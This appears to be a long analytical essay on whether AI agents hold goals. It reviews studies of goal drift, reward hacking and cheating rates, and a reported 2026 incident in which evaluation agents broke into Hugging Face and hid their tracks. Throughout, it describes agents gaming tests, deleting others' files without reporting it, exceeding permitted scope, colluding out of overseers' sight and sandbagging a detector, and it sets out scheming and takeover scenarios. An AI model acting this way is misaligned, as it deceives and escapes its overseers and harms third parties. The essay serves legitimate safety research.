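Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running each task 30 times. Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks where block heights were unknown. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them. GPT-4o could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

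The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and mostly kept that order on a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests the score measures something fairly stable about each model. Encouragement had only a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the model fell well short of what it could have done.

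These results are out of date, and they leave out reasoning models, which matter most for the question about reinforcement learning. Everitt and colleagues tried some but couldn't test them systematically, because the models kept making up the environment's replies. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote programs to check its own predictions in unfamiliar games, would probably do much better at this kind of task.

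A low score also doesn't show that a model has no goals, because the test covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model that had brevity as a goal would have a reason to stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues point out that animals and people make similar trade-offs, for instance to save energy.

### Holding on to a goal

An agent may work hard on the right goal at first but later drift from it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) tested this by having models manage a simulated investment portfolio with a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in it. The available stocks were either profitable with high emissions or less profitable with low emissions, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was pursuing.

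The drift score compared each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent normally put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal, but only 60% in the test, its drift score was 0.2.

In the first test, the agent received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of successful competitors, all favouring the other goal but never ordering it to switch. After 30 simulated quarters, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the agent's goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when its goal was to cut emissions. Adding a few sentences to the instructions to say that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. While designing the test, Arike and colleagues noticed that pressure worked best when it appealed to the habits companies train into their assistants. For instance, an email about helping pension funds influenced the agents more than a blunt demand.

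In the second, harder test, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then switch back. Safety researchers worry that a system might start pursuing a means, such as money, as an end in itself, and this tests for an early form of that problem.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet resumed buying the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and roughly 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit. It had trouble selling the old stocks in the most difficult version, where its score for failing to sell was 0.72. Arike and colleagues still describe Claude's adherence in their hardest setting as nearly perfect over more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. But in the first test, when the goal was profit and the instructions lacked the extra sentences, Claude was one of the two models that drifted most, with a score above 0.9.

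The agents that kept chasing profit may look as if they had come to want it. But Arike and colleagues found a simpler explanation by changing what was in the agents' context:

- They replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long message that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone wasn't the cause.
- They kept the portfolio but deleted the record of how the agent had built it. Longer profit-seeking phases then no longer led to more drift.
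- They replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings. The more of these the context contained, the worse the agent did afterwards.

The agents seem to have been copying their own past behaviour, much as a base model continues whatever text it receives. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations in the last experiment weren't statistically significant. If the agents were copying themselves, the drift was a failure of goal-directedness rather than a sign of a new goal.

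All four models in this study date from 2024. Current agents regularly work for much longer, so the exact token counts are a poor guide to their behaviour. The experiments with the agents' context are more useful today because researchers can use them to check whether persistent behaviour comes from habit before attributing it to a goal.

### Systematic errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask what a model's mistakes look like when it does fail. A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time. A model that is a "hot mess" should go wrong in a different way each time. They ran models repeatedly on the same problems and divided the errors into two parts:

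$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. *Incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Here is how it works for three imaginary models, when the correct answer is 10:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
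| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 half the time, 13 half the time | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 half the time, 16 half the time | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3), so unlike the models in the previous two studies, these had been through a good deal of reinforcement learning. The tests included multiple-choice science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its errors that were random. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but no more coherent on hard tasks, and sometimes less.

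In a separate experiment, they trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, which means the models learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than an AI's determined pursuit of a goal it wasn't trained to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

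Two critiques argue that the experiments don't support this. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the framing shifts between a narrow technical meaning of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. The objection is fair, because incoherence here is the share of error that comes from variance, which can rise even when both bias and variance fall. If the third model in the table reduced its squared bias from 9 to 1 and its variance from 9 to 3, its total error would fall from 18 to 4, but its incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

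*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not settle the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by how long models spent reasoning about them. But models tend to reason longest about the questions they find hardest, and guessing produces scattered answers. So the difficulty of the questions might explain the pattern even if longer reasoning does not make models less coherent.

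Scattered errors on a task could also come from an agent steadily pursuing a different goal. Suppose an agent cared only about avoiding shutdown, which sometimes required failing its assigned task and sometimes required doing it well. Its failures would look random if we measured only its performance on the task. Goal-directed systems adapt to circumstances, so they needn't do the same thing every time.

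The study is good evidence that the reasoning models of 2025 didn't optimize with ruthless efficiency for whatever people asked them to do. It is much weaker evidence about hidden goals, which Hägele and colleagues say their method can't measure with confidence. They also draw a practical conclusion that has held up well. If we can expect random failures to dominate, the systematic failures most worth studying are those that developers train in by mistake, mainly reward hacking.

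### How researchers count cheating

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that faulty code passes. It is the easiest kind of unintended goal pursuit to count, though still not easy. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that researchers usually rely on people or other AI models to spot it, and both can be unreliable. To address this, the benchmark plants shortcuts in ordinary programming tasks where software can automatically detect whether an agent has used them.

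A planted shortcut can reveal only cheating that someone anticipated. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead used an AI monitor to review everything five leading models wrote and did during cybersecurity tests. It counted a model as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The monitor probably missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

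All the frontier models that Britain's safety institute tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Nobody had prompted them to. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a forbidden action and then took it anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself. So misunderstanding the rules doesn't explain all of the cheating.

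Cheating alone doesn't show whether a model wants the reward itself or has picked up a habit that used to earn reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a well-known video game agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. They are developing a test for reward-seeking in language models that gives a model contrasting beliefs about what earns reward. If the model's behaviour follows those beliefs, that is better evidence of a goal than successful cheating, however frequent.

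### Before and after reinforcement learning

The best way to find out whether reinforcement learning causes unintended behaviour is to compare the same model before and after training. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans did this in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

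Jiao and colleagues rewarded the model for its own points when it played against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, which earns 50 points over ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, compared with 30 for cooperating.

They then gave the original and the trained model tests unrelated to this game. In the Dictator Game, a player decides how to split something of value with someone who has no say. Another test asked the models to choose between ways of dividing a payoff, and a third was a questionnaire about narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish than the original.

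Because the two models differed only in the training, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning on a narrow task can change behaviour elsewhere. It is less clear whether the model learned to value its own payoff or to play a more selfish character, as janus's account of simulators would suggest. Answers to a narcissism questionnaire fit the second explanation at least as well as the first.

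The result also depends on the opponent. Against a player who starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, ten rounds of cooperation earn 30 points, while ten rounds of defection earn only 14. The same algorithm, game and amount of training would favour cooperation against this player. So the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can spread selfishness when selfish play earns more points, but it doesn't show that it makes models selfish in general.

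Researchers can also build flaws into a training environment on purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a model reads a simulated regulation, along with its role and task, and proposes a strategy. A simulator works out the strategy's outcome and scores it. Whenever the model succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the researchers patch that loophole and continue training, so the model has to find loopholes that the earlier patches miss. A company that keeps fixing its training environments one exploit at a time could create a similar pressure by accident. A strategy that exploits a badly written regulation needn't break any rule, so a monitor that looks only for prohibited actions wouldn't catch it.

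### Comparing related models

Most outsiders can't retrain a leading model, so they often compare closely related finished models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), researchers gave many leading models the same tasks, with tools and opportunities to cheat. DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3, though DeepSeek built both on the same pretrained network. The researchers treat the difference as strong evidence of a link between reinforcement learning and cheating.

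The comparison isn't quite a before-and-after test of reinforcement learning, though, because DeepSeek gave V3 the usual training on example answers, followed by some reinforcement learning. R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so it had more training on outcomes than V3 and less training in how a helpful assistant behaves. Either difference could explain why it cheated more. Today's commercial models generally get large amounts of both kinds of training.

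In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Simple changes that made the environments harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before.

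EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found a larger difference between two models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B. Researchers trained both on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new kinds. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about a quarter of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The models were equally able to find exploits but differed at least fivefold in how readily they used them.

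The experiment fine-tuned models to copy examples rather than earn rewards, so it doesn't show what reinforcement learning does. But the researchers also found that Qwen had been slow to learn to hack in reinforcement learning environments, and they suspect that the two findings are related. If so, the same agentic training could produce quite different habits in two models that differed before training.

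There is evidence that models that learn to cheat can go on to behave worse. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites several 2025 studies that link learned cheating to deception and to awareness of being tested. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic published similar findings in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment. These findings make it more important to know how often agentic training teaches cheating.

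### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The best current comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which the company keeps private so that they don't end up in training data. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model tries every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

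| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results, names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as their developers.

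The small differences in this table don't mean much. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the large differences are real, since Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8%.

All these companies train their models to act as agents. If misbehaviour simply rose with the amount of agentic training, the most heavily trained agents should cheat the most. Outsiders can't check this directly because companies don't publish how much of this training each model gets. But to produce the differences in this table, cheating would have to rise extremely steeply with training, or the amounts of training would have to differ enormously. If each doubling of agentic training doubled the odds of cheating,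 going from 0.8% to 62.8% would take nearly eight doublings, so Gemini 3.8 Flash would need to have had about 200 times as much agentic training as GPT-6.2 Astra. That is hard to believe, since Astra belongs to a family of exceptionally strong agents and its developer has invested heavily in reinforcement learning for years.

Newer Claude and Gemini models also cheat less than older ones, though they probably had at least as much agentic training. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheat at rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, all far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

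Agentic training could still increase cheating when other factors are held constant, as the DeepSeek comparison suggests. But those factors clearly do change, and together they matter much more than the amount of training. The rates in the table also don't measure goal-directedness, because a model can become better at pursuing the goals people give it while cheating less.

### Why the rates differ so much

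Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does now and then. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) turns this into a prediction about cheating. The researchers studied training in which an AI judge marks the answers. Such judges can have strange flaws, such as accepting a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Before training, the researchers measured how often the judge accepts each worthless pattern (its false positive rate, $\text{FPR}$) and how often the model produces that pattern anyway ($\hat{p}$). If the model writes $N$ responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded cheats per step is

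$$N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

They call this the pattern's *exposure*. Suppose a model writes 256 responses per step. One pattern fools the judge every time, but the model produces it only once in a million responses, so it earns a reward about once every 3,900 steps. Another pattern fools the judge only 20% of the time but appears in 2% of responses, so it earns a reward about once per step. The model will probably learn the second pattern long before the first, and each reward makes that pattern more common, which raises its exposure.

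In four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern and predicted in advance which other pattern would replace it. They were right in three runs, while predictions based on how easily each pattern fooled the judge were right in none. Four runs are very few, and the experiment involved an AI judge marking answers, not agents working on long tasks. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those details. Two companies could do the same amount of reinforcement learning and get very different models because one had better scoring or started with a better-behaved model.

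A model's behaviour after training also depends on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on teams of agents built from six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, and their team's shared record was still empty, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, 34% still cheated.

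Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, as did 2% of the others.

Seeing another agent's work doesn't change a model's weights, so training can't explain these differences. They look a lot like the copying that Arike and colleagues found in the portfolio experiments, except that here the agents copied one another. A model that rarely cheats by itself may cheat often in a group, and companies increasingly run their agents in groups. (The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were sharing messages too.)

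### How far to trust a low score

Some models may behave well in tests because they can tell they're being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated (discussed in detail in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If a model recognized 90% of tests and never cheated in those, a measured cheating rate of 0.8% would mean a rate of 8% when it didn't think it was being tested. These numbers are invented, and nothing in Gray Swan's results shows that this happened, but an outside tester can't easily rule it out.

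In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* experiments, some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. The researchers suggest that companies' later training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, so a rate of 0.8% may not hold for tasks that the agent can't complete honestly.

After some cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added a security exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will break the rules or admit failure. The company says that reducing reward hacking during reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance, although its models' scores on Gray Swan's test have improved.

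Even if the measured rate of cheating is accurate and stays low, cheating will matter more as agents become more capable and do more of the world's work. AISI warns that better models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage. If agents cheated on 0.8% of tasks, a company that ran a million tasks a day would have about 8,000 cases to find each day.

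## Task goals or lasting goals: what remains of the agency-level critique

The original agency-level critique still applies to a chatbot that only answers questions, but not to a coding agent that tries one approach after another until its tests pass. By Soares's behaviourist standard, that agent wants the tests to pass. But someone else chose that goal, and the agent may stop pursuing it once the task is over. A more defensible version of the critique in 2026 is that models do pursue goals, but these goals are set by the task and end with it.

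If that is right, a model may cheat, cut corners and cause accidents, but it won't use this week's work to prepare for something next year. A goal that outlasted the episode would show up in trade-offs, with the agent giving up something that counts in the present task, such as part of its score, to gain something after the task ends.

### Four ways of pursuing a goal

Suppose a company asks an agent to make a slow program finish in under one second.

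| Case | What the agent does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Following an instruction | Rewrites the slow part of the program | The instruction is harmful, or the agent makes a mistake |
| Pursuing the assigned goal by unintended means | Shuts down another team's jobs to free up the server | Harm to anyone the task didn't mention |
| Seeking reward within the episode | Alters the timer so that it always shows half a second | Bad work that looks good, and interference with the scoring |
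| Holding an aim that outlasts the episode | Speeds up the program, but leaves a hidden way in for later copies of itself | Good behaviour under test, followed by harm when the agent can get away with it |

An agent that shuts down another team's jobs is still pursuing what the company asked for, whereas one that alters the timer is pursuing the score. The company could tell them apart by announcing that it will use its own clock. Altering the timer would then be pointless, but shutting down the other jobs would still help. An agent that leaves a backdoor is the hardest to catch, because it has also done the job properly.

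The cases also differ in what limits the damage. An agent using unintended means has no reason to continue once it has finished the task. An agent seeking reward within the episode may attack the scoring system, but its actions have to take effect before the score comes in. An agent with a lasting aim has no such deadline, so it can behave well while its chance of success (the $p$ in Carlsmith's inequality) is low and act when that chance is high.

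The original critique was that models have no goals *of their own*, which rules out reward-seeking and lasting aims but not following instructions. Unintended means are a borderline case, since the model chooses its own method for reaching the user's goal. But the arguments behind the critique implied more than its wording. Karnofsky's tool would only have recommended shutting down the other jobs, not done so itself, and pretraining does not reward a model for making a program faster. Neither argument would lead us to expect as much cheating as testers now measure. Critics who restate the claim concede that models use unintended means and seek reward, and deny only that they have lasting aims.

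### Did the agents do what they were asked?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in is the best test case so far for the restated critique because investigators could read much of the agents' reasoning.

LeCun sees a failure of containment. Forlini quotes him as saying that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes (the sealed-off computers meant to hold them) were leaky and horribly designed. He considers such incidents totally preventable. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, similarly says in Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent did the job it had been given by cheating. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, replies that hacking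 another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the job. But he doesn't think the model had developed malicious goals of its own either.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) treats the agents' actions as an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the evaluation, but still calls the behaviour misaligned.

LeCun's remark is wrong as a description of the agents' instructions. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they did so despite realizing it was unethical and outside their task.

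LeCun is closer to the truth if "asked" includes whatever training rewarded. OpenAI found that similar behaviour had earned rewards before. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, which the website didn't allow, so it took control of the computer and changed the time that way. This kind of behaviour became more common as training went on. But nobody at OpenAI meant to ask for it, and a gap between what developers reward and what they intend is thought to be one of the main causes of misalignment.

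LeCun's point about containment is good, and OpenAI largely accepts it. The company says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. His point is compatible with an explanation based on motives, since weak containment explains how the agents got out but not why they tried.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior mostly to persistence. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. Agents were therefore nearly 50 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had solved as one that some model had. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. An agent that gave up easily would have been less useful but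 would have done no harm, which is why OpenAI says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment.

### Harm without lasting goals

The incident didn't require lasting goals. The agents' goal was to pass an evaluation, and most of what they did makes sense as an attempt to pass it by unintended means.

Reward-seeking better explains some of the agents' behavior. Many of them had already worked out the correct answers by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they kept going because they believed, from a public description of the test, that the scoring system would also check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so days of further work did not improve their scores. The agents were trying to satisfy the scoring system. If their goal had been only to find the correct answers, they would have stopped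 once they had them.

Experiments on an earlier model support the same conclusion. Apollo Research applied the contrasting-beliefs test from Højmark and colleagues to versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through reinforcement learning, before any safety training. These versions often sided with the grader against users or developers, and did so more as training continued. This is fairly direct evidence of reward-seeking, but it reveals little about lasting goals, because siding with the grader is rewarded within the episode.

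Some agents' behavior in the incident doesn't fit reward-seeking within an episode. METR found that they volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, so that other agents could learn how the scoring worked. An agent that cared only about its own score would have left the experiments to others.

The sacrifice was often small. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and told some of them that they had already lost any chance of a passing score. But *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a forum post about this behaviour, notes that some agents helped even after solving their own tasks honestly. The post suggests that OpenAI had trained agents in groups and rewarded them for the group's total.

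Suppose five agents each have a 5% chance of passing a task. On average, they will pass 0.25 tasks between them. If one agent gives up its own chance to run an experiment that raises the others' chances to 30%, the expected total rises to 1.2. An agent rewarded only for its own result loses 0.05 by doing this, while an agent rewarded for the total gains 0.95. When OpenAI trained agents to play the video game Dota 2, it used a setting called "team spirit", between 0 and 1, that set how much weight each agent's reward gave to the team's average. In the example, any setting above about 0.21 is enough for an agent to raise its expected reward by giving up its own chance.

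OpenAI hasn't said that it rewarded these models this way, but it says it trains agents to work together on shared tasks and thinks the unauthorized cooperation came from that training.

A commenter on the post proposed a different explanation. An agent trained as a helper may learn to carry out whatever instructions it encounters, as an ant follows a scent trail without knowing what the colony needs. If so, sacrifices should depend on how hard recruiters push, rather than on how much the group stands to gain, as they would if the agents had learned to value the group's reward. METR's evidence gives some support to each explanation. Recruiters did apply pressure, but one agent that still had a chance of passing weighed the group's benefit against its own risk and pulled out of an experiment.

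Both explanations involve habits that were rewarded in training, and neither requires an agent to care about anything after the evaluation. But the restated critique is about each agent separately, and as with Drexler's AI services, that doesn't settle what the agents will do together. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, points out that the agents' projects continued over several agent "lifetimes". One agent passed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and the second organized hundreds of others. The project outlasted any one agent's episode, even if no agent had a goal that extended beyond its own.

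### How close was this to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the attack was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Those earlier cases typically involved one agent editing a test or finding an answer file. In July, over a thousand agents worked together on long projects to undermine the scoring and hide what they had done. Cotra thinks another equally large jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to try to keep a group of copies running secretly inside an AI company. That group could then influence the models the company builds next.

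The comparison is useful, but "more than half" is a judgement, not a measurement. The remaining distance may also differ in kind from the distance already covered. More agents could cooperate for longer on passing an evaluation without any of them having a goal of surviving past its end. But an evaluation that lasted months would give agents plenty of reason to stay hidden and keep control of computers until it finished, even without a lasting goal.

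Several findings suggest that the agents' aims were fairly narrow. Greenblatt (2026), another investigator, writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They did tamper with records of their own actions, but to fool an automatic scorer. Some agents refused to take part and called what the others were doing unethical. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that ordinary customers' agents get. A fixed determination to break in would probably not disappear so easily.

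The investigation can't rule out lasting goals, however. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They had no access to the main model and could study only its records. They also looked almost entirely at one week, although agents had been communicating without permission during training since May.

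METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published before the July attack. It reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The July attack was much larger than anything in the study, but this description still fits it reasonably well.

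### Why training might keep goals short

Whether this continues depends on what further training favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares the motives that could survive it. A motive is "fit" if it leads to behaviour that training and developers tend to keep. Several motives could be equally fit, because they would all produce high scores:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode.
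- A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the credit that its present action will receive.
- An *influence-seeker* wants to be the version of the model that the company keeps and uses, and will give up reward if necessary.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, and scores well now so that it can pursue it later.

The credit an action receives is called its return. At step $t$ it is

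$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ is the same discount as in Sutton's formula. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma$ is 1, every action has the same return, so an agent that cares about each action separately behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. The two come apart when different actions earn different rewards. Redwood Research thinks the agent focused on single actions might be safer, since a takeover would take many steps and each step would have little reason to help the others.

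There are good reasons to expect training to favour short-term motives over scheming. A schemer has to keep checking whether playing along is still the best plan. This checking never improves its score in training, so training might remove it, much as Cohen and Hutter expect to happen to a hidden planner, and leave a model that just aims to score well. Thinking about later episodes also takes time that the model could spend on the task.

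Training can penalize long-term motives more directly when one episode affects another. Suppose developers reward a model, in a separate episode, for admitting whether it cheated on an earlier task. A model that cares only about the current episode will confess to earn the reward. A model that also wants high rewards in future episodes has a reason to keep quiet, because the developers will fix any flaw it reports. If it does, it scores worse, and training pushes it towards caring only about the current episode. The change required may be small, because both models want reward and differ only in which episodes' rewards they count.

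But how long a short-term goal lasts depends on the length of the episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which needn't match a single conversation. An agent that is rewarded after fixing one bug has almost no chance of taking over anything first. If developers instead score months of work as a whole, the agent has months in which to try. The restated critique therefore becomes less reassuring as companies train on longer tasks, even if it remains true.

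### Why lasting goals might appear anyway

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander calls the attack a perfect example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. He expects training AIs to succeed at tasks to produce wants at several levels: to succeed at the present task, to do the kinds of things that worked before, and to gain abilities that help with tasks in general. That last want could easily outlive the task, just as someone who has learned to collect useful contacts keeps them after a project ends.

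A model may also start out with a broad idea of whose reward counts. Pretraining text usually treats "Claude" or "ChatGPT" as a single thing, and the companies' character training reinforces this. If the model later learns to seek reward, it might seek it for every copy of itself. In one experiment, a model that had learned to cheat was asked to write instructions for a cheating detector. It deliberately wrote weak ones, although nobody was going to use the detector on it in that episode. This is only weak evidence, since the researchers had built the model to cheat.

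Training also doesn't always penalize a concern for later episodes. If each episode is completely separate, a model that cares about the next one can't affect it, so it behaves the same as a model that doesn't care and gets the same score. Its concern might survive training without the model hiding anything.

The strongest pressure towards lasting goals may come from developers trying to remove bad behaviour. Redwood Research describes *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training process in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model whose goals concern only the current episode should accept, even if it correctly predicts that its developers will then withdraw the model. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline and wait.

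Suppose that 90 out of 100 misaligned models seek reward only within the episode and 10 have lasting aims. If testing catches 95% of the reward-seekers but only 5% of the models with lasting aims, about 4.5 reward-seekers and 9.5 models with lasting aims will get through. The share of misaligned models with lasting aims will rise from a tenth to about two thirds. These numbers are invented, and honest tests may work much less well than this, because a model has little reason to believe the offer. But any method that removes only visible misalignment will tend to have this effect.

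A motive could also change after training. An agent that cares only about today's reward has no reason to protect that preference, whereas even a slight interest in the long term gives an agent a reason to make that interest last. If agents keep notes, share memories or keep learning during use, the long-term interest might gradually become dominant. The July agents picked up goals from one another. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to do something unauthorized, then went ahead once another agent told it to. But this also shows how easily such agents change direction, which would make it hard for any one of them to follow a secret plan for long.

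One 2026 estimate for the near future gives a 55% chance that a reward-seeking model will seek reward only within the episode, a 25% chance that it will care about later episodes and hide this to avoid retraining, and a 20% chance that it will care about them without hiding it. These are guesses, but the restated critique would need much more confidence than they provide.

### Could a decent character last?

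More hopefully, the model may never become a reward-seeker of any kind. It may already have learned to be a helpful and honest assistant before most of its reinforcement learning, and that character may persist. This is the same buffer from pretraining, strengthened by the companies' own training.

This reply partly conflicts with the restated critique, because a model that cares about honesty in every conversation, even when no reward depends on it, has a lasting aim. People who rely on good character for safety hope that training will produce lasting aims of the right kind, while those who rely on the critique hope for none. An agent with no aims beyond its task would have no objection to harming people who aren't part of that task.

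Developers can try to protect the character with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that exploiting flaws is acceptable in this exercise. The model can then earn the reward for cheating without learning to think of itself as a cheat. The developers leave the permission out after release. Redwood Research says that such techniques could help a well-meaning model score almost as well in training as one that seeks reward, which would remove much of the pressure on it to change. Even partial success might be valuable. A model with mixed motives may behave better when it believes that training is over, because the wish to score well then matters less.

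The agents that refused to join the attack are encouraging in this respect. They had the same kind of training as the others and could see what their peers were gaining, but still declined. However, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time the attack began did join, though some perhaps only briefly.

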